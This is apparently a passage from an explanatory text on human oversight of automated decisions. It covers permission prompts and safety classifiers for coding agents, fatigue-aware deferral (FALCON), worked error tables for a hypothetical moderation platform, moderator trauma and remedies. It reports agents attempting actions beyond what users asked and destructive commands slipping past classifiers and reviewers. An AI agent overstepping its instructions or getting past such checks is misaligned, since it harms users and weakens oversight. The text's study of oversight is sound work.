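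Even an attentive user can't properly review some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the user's files.

### What developers changed

Developers have mostly responded by making their agents ask less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing, which lets an agent act freely within fixed boundaries, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automated reviewer that approved 99.1% of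 requests to act outside the sandbox in internal use.

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had caught only 6. A person who reviewed every command the classifier allowed, but no more carefully than these testers, would therefore have added little protection. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

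People don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day with an agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action individually. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

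The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The simulated day was too short to show much about fatigue, and Yan cautions that the designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the difference.

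### A deferral rule that accounts for fatigue

Instead of applying a fixed limit, a model could take into account how much work the expert has already done. Zhang and colleagues developed a method called FALCON that does this. It assumes that an expert's accuracy depends on n, the number of cases the expert has decided in the current session. Accuracy rises briefly as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

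accuracy during warm-up = start + (peak − start) × (n / n at peak)²

accuracy afterwards = minimum + (peak − minimum) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n at midpoint)))

The midpoint is where accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its minimum, and k sets how steeply it falls. In a 100-case session with one set of the paper's values, the expert starts at 80% accuracy and almost immediately reaches 95%. Accuracy is still 92% after 20 cases but falls to 73% after 50 and about 50% after 100.

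FALCON takes each image and n as input, and learns by trial and error which decisions give the highest accuracy over the session. Each deferral raises n, which affects later cases, so the policy can learn to handle a moderately hard case itself and save the expert for harder ones.

The operator also sets a lower and an upper limit on the expert's workload. During training, a penalty on deferral grows until the workload falls below the upper limit, and another penalty raises the workload if it drops below the lower one. With limits of 55% and 65% of cases, the model's coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, is about 40%. Zhang and colleagues use the lower limit to control coverage, but an operator could also use it to make sure reviewers get enough practice.

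On all four image collections tested, FALCON did better than four methods that ignore fatigue. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best competitor. Its lead on the other three collections was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. A separate CIFAR-100 test used experts who were not used in training and whose accuracy dropped from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. With these experts, FALCON averaged 71.7% and the best competitor averaged 67.5%.

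Zhang and colleagues assumed the fatigue curves rather than measuring them. They took the general shape from psychological research and drew the exact values at random from chosen ranges. Their simulated experts find every case equally tiring, are as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one, and recover only between sessions. FALCON also did best when the simulation followed the decline in the mammography study, but that test didn't involve real people using the system either. The results show that tracking workload helps if fatigue follows such a curve, and a platform would have to measure its own reviewers to know whether it does.

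### How more deferral can cause more errors

Workload affects accuracy, which changes the calculation for the hypothetical platform. Suppose, using invented error rates, that it has 50 reviewers who each decide 800 posts a day, or 40,000 in total, and misjudge 2% of the posts from group B. To review more posts they have to work faster, and their error rate on all the posts they review rises to 6% at 1,200 posts each and 12% at 1,600.

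| Posts reviewed from B | Reviewers' error rate | Model's errors in B | Reviewers' errors in B | Total errors in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 2% | 6,000 | 800 | 6,800 |
| 60,000 | 6% | 3,000 | 3,600 | 6,600 |
| 80,000 | 12% | 0 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

Reviewing all 80,000 posts causes 3,000 more errors than reviewing 60,000 and leaving the rest to the model. The extra work raises the reviewers' error rate from 6% to 12%, which adds 3,600 errors on the 60,000 posts they would have reviewed anyway. They are still more accurate than the model, which misjudges 15% of posts, so on the other 20,000 they make 2,400 errors instead of the model's 3,000.

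A rule that compares e with q one post at a time misses this cost and would defer the whole group. The rule needs another term on the cost side, next to the review cost and the shadow price of a slot:

errors caused elsewhere = posts already under review × fall in accuracy per extra post

As the number of posts sent to reviewers rises from 60,000 to 80,000, their accuracy falls by an average of 0.000003 per extra post. Across the first 60,000 posts, that drop causes 0.18 more errors for each post added, six times the 0.03 errors prevented by having a reviewer judge the added post instead of the model.

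Even the step from 40,000 to 60,000 isn't worth the money, because it costs 2,000 units in reviews and prevents only 200 errors, worth 200 units.

### Harm to moderators

Some of the harm from reviewing posts may continue after the shift ends. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators. In a later lawsuit in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to court documents from 2024. Neither case shows how common the harm is, because a settlement doesn't establish what caused an illness and people who sue may be more unwell than their colleagues.

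*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 213 moderators, including people who had not sued. The more often moderators saw distressing content, the more psychological distress they reported.

This is a reason to worry about queues made up only of deferred cases. Suppose 1 post in 200 is disturbing in an ordinary mix, but 1 in 5 after the model removes the easy cases. A reviewer who handles 800 posts a day would see 4 disturbing posts from the ordinary mix and 160 from the filtered queue. Automation could reduce the number of people who see such material while making the job much worse for those who remain. The survey doesn't show whether the same 160 posts would do less harm with harmless ones in between, so mixing is certain to reduce harm only if each person also sees fewer disturbing posts.

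### Choosing a remedy

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes different measures for different causes, such as rotating reviewers between tasks to reduce fatigue and having them practice regularly without AI to prevent loss of skill. It also suggests adding deliberate friction, so that reviewers have to engage with the agent's output before they approve it. These proposals still need testing.

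Some evidence suggests that the loss of skill is real. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

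| Problem | How an operator can recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls during a shift and recovers after rest | Breaks, rotation, a limit per shift |
| Habituation | Reviewers wave through even the first requests of the day | Fewer needless requests |
| Over-reliance | Reviewers do worse when they see a wrong prediction | Hiding the prediction until they have answered |
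| Loss of skill | Accuracy without the model falls over months | Regular work without the model |

If reviewers on the hypothetical platform rest for ten minutes in every hour and otherwise work at the same pace, they decide a sixth fewer posts. At the normal load of 40,000 posts, breaks can't reduce the total number of errors. Even if rested reviewers made no mistakes, the model's errors on the extra posts left to it would outnumber the errors avoided. At 60,000 posts, breaks reduce total errors if they lower the reviewers' error rate from 6% to below 4.2%. A platform may still owe its staff breaks at the normal load to protect their health.

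Batching groups similar requests, so a reviewer can settle twenty copies of the same post with one decision. This fits the finding that clinicians accept fewer reminders when more of them are repeats. An AI agent's plan is also a kind of batch, and users examine plans much more critically than single commands. But batching violent videos concentrates exposure that a platform should spread out, and one careless decision on a batch of twenty can cause twenty mistakes.

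Mixing in easy cases gives reviewers some relief from hard or disturbing ones. But if half the queue is easy, reviewers have time for only half as many of the cases that need them. Adding harmless posts also makes violations rarer, which can bring back the prevalence effect, so the mix should include some obvious violations that aren't distressing. Posts from the random audit are a good source of easy cases, since the platform needs people to review them anyway.

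The platform hides known test items, which are posts with an established answer, among the other posts in the queue. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If one post in 50 is a test, each reviewer on the hypothetical platform gets about two an hour, and the tests take up 2% of the team's time. Over 20 working days, the team answers a total of about 2,000 tests for each hour of the shift. That is enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point and to show whether accuracy falls in the afternoon. The tests have to resemble real posts, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

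A cap on questions is the only one of these measures that directly limits the load. Questions about permanent actions, such as erasing an account, may need a separate allowance. The operator can guess the first cap and adjust it based on how reviewers do on the test items, lowering it if errors rise late in the shift. If reviewers fail as many test items early in the shift as late, fatigue is not the main problem and a lower cap may not help. The operator should then check whether most of the questions were worth asking.
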